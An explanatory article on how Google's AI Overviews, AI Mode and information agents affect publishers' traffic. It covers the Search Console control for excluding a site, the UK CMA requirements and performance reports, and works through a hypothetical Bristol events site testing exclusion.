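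A page's click-through rate can rise while its visits fall. If a page appears in ordinary results 10,000 times a month and 3 percent of those appearances lead to a click, it gets 300 visits. If AI answers replace those results and link to the page only 2,000 times a month, a 5 percent rate brings 100 visits.

### Why updates may be different

Many searches are for a fact that a summary can provide. People often set up an agent because they want to act on its updates, such as by renting an apartment or buying shoes, and they usually need the website to do that. An update with a football score gives them much less reason to click.

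In the Pew study, the sources in an Overview also competed with a full page of ordinary results. An update has no such list below it, so its few links could attract more than 1 percent of clicks.

AI Mode also lacks that list. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group of participants to AI Mode for every search, and those who stayed in the group clicked through to publishers much less than people using ordinary Search. But many participants left the group or installed tools to avoid AI Mode, so the researchers treat the result as exploratory.

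The studies also measure clicks per search, but an agent is meant to reduce the number of searches. In the experiment, Overviews did not change how often people searched. If people search less because of an agent, a site could lose visits even if every user opened every update and clicked the link.

### Keeping a site out of AI features

Site owners can keep their pages out of Google's AI answers through Search Console, Google's free service for managing how a site appears in Search. Google began testing the control in the United Kingdom on 3 June 2026, and exclusions first took effect on 17 June. By 31 August, the control was available to all websites worldwide, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026).

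The control is under Settings, in a section called "Search generative AI". Sites are included by default. Excluding a site removes its links from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Google also stops using the site's pages for grounding, which means basing an AI answer on retrieved pages. Part of a site can follow the site-wide setting or have its own, so a newspaper could exclude its recipes and keep its news included. Changes generally take a few days.

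Google's *Search generative AI control* warns that a site excluded from Search's generative AI features will get no traffic from them, though similar material from other sites may still appear there. The setting does not affect the site's ranking elsewhere in Search. It also does not change a shop's separate choices in Merchant Center and Google Ads, so its product listings may still appear after it excludes its pages.

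News sites that opt out of Google's AI search features may also lose some Top Stories placements. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* reports that the tracking company NewzDash looked at American results with a Top Stories panel and found the panel inside an AI Overview in 15.5 percent of them. NewzDash's founder thinks excluded sites will probably lose those placements, but Google has not confirmed this.

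Owners had blunter tools before, and these still work:

| Control | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Search generative AI control | Links and content in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover's AI features | All traffic from those features |
| nosnippet | Text from the page in AI Overviews | The description under the page's ordinary search result |
| Google-Extended | Use of the site for training Gemini models and for answers in the Gemini app | No loss of ranking, but the site can still appear in AI Mode |
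| noindex | The page appearing anywhere in Google Search | All Google Search traffic |

Opinions differ on whether the new control helps publishers. Rahul Jain, whose company helps brands appear in AI answers, argues that opting out will hurt most publishers more than it helps them. The researchers Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies think an opt-out will not protect publishers' business models. A publisher acting alone has little power over Google, because Google can usually find the same news elsewhere.

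### Whether the control covers agents

Google does not appear to have said whether excluding a site also keeps it out of information agents' updates. The published list of features includes AI Mode but does not mention agents or monitoring. The exclusion probably applies to agents because they are part of AI Mode, but this is an assumption.

The position in the United Kingdom is somewhat firmer. On the day Google announced the control, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered it to let publishers withhold their content from its AI features. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* covers any feature within general search that depends on generative AI, and lists AI Overviews and AI Mode only as examples. Google must adapt the controls as the features change, and must not penalise sites that use the controls. SCL's *CMA imposes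 new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act* adds that the requirement will apply to the Search changes Google announced in May, when it introduced information agents.

Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until March 2027 to offer a control for individual pages. The order covers only what Google shows to people in the United Kingdom, so a publisher in Chicago can't rely on it for American readers.

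### What the performance reports count

Search Console's generative AI performance reports first appeared in June with impressions but no clicks. Owners could see which pages Google had shown, when, in which countries and on what types of device. The December change added clicks and click-through rates. Google also announced query groups, which sort searches into topics, and a figure for a site's share of AI impressions. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) described both as still to come. Google won't show individual searches for privacy reasons.

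Google does not appear to have said whether the reports count information agents' updates. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* defines the country as where a search began and the device as the one the person is searching on. It is unclear how these definitions would apply to an update that arrives three weeks after the request. If Google counts updates, it adds them to the totals for AI features, and the site owner cannot separate them.

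From 13 August, a logging error reduced the impressions in the Search report, according to Search Engine Land (2026), although sites' real visibility had not changed. An owner who compared July with late August could mistake the error for a loss of visibility.

The reports also can't show how many people would have visited a site if Google had not answered their questions. A site with 500 AI clicks may have gained 500 readers overall or lost 2,000.

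### How Google chooses sources, and where adverts might appear

Google has not explained how agents choose their sources. For its AI features in general, it advises site owners to publish original material that readers can't easily get elsewhere, and to organise it clearly. Users can pick Preferred Sources, sites they want to see more prominently in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but Google does not appear to have said whether these choices affect agents.

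This matters most when many sites have the same news. If 40 sites report a sneaker release and an update links to three, the other 37 get nothing from it, even if their articles are good. *The publisher conduct requirement* (CMA, 2026) obliges Google to explain how it selects content for attribution, so British publishers should eventually learn more about how these links are chosen.

Google has apparently not said whether updates will carry adverts either. PPC Land noted that the launch announcement for agents did not mention advertising in their notifications. Google did introduce sponsored placements within AI Mode conversations in June. If it also sells space in updates, a shop could pay to appear in one that would otherwise link only to a rival. Users would then need a clear label to tell paid placements from products the agent had found.

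### An example: a local events site

A hypothetical site lists concerts and children's activities in Bristol and earns money from adverts and ticket commissions. Over four weeks, it gets 20,000 clicks from Google Search, including 1,200 from AI features.

If the owner excludes the site, it loses those 1,200 clicks, or 6 percent of the total. The other 18,800 would have to grow by about 6.4 percent to make up for the loss. The owner can't tell from the experiment with hidden Overviews whether they would, because the experiment removed the whole summary, while excluding one site leaves the summary in place with links to its competitors.

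The owner can test this on part of the site. Suppose the music and family sections each got 5,000 Google clicks in the last three weeks. The owner excludes the music section, waits a week for the change to take effect, then counts clicks for three weeks. Music gets 4,600 clicks and family gets 5,100. If clicks to the music section would otherwise have grown as much as clicks to the family section, the exclusion reduced them by about 500.

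A big festival or a school holiday could produce the same difference, so the owner should repeat the test with the sections swapped. Each week, the log should include:

- total Google clicks, AI clicks and AI impressions for each section
- ticket sales and newsletter sign-ups from Google visitors
- the time each new listing went online
- holidays, major events and any reporting errors that Google announces.

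None of this isolates the effect on agents, so the owner can also set up two information agents before the test, one asking for new concerts in Bristol and the other for new children's activities. The owner should log which sites each update links to and how long after the listing it arrived. If the concert agent regularly linked to the site before the exclusion and never does afterwards, the control probably covers agents. If the links continue for weeks, it probably doesn't.

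With these figures, the owner should stay included unless the swapped test gives the opposite result. Ticket sales matter more than clicks in that decision, since one reader who arrives from an update and buys two tickets may be worth more than 50 who only read the listings. The owner should also offer an email alert for new events, which brings readers to the site whether or not Google links to it.
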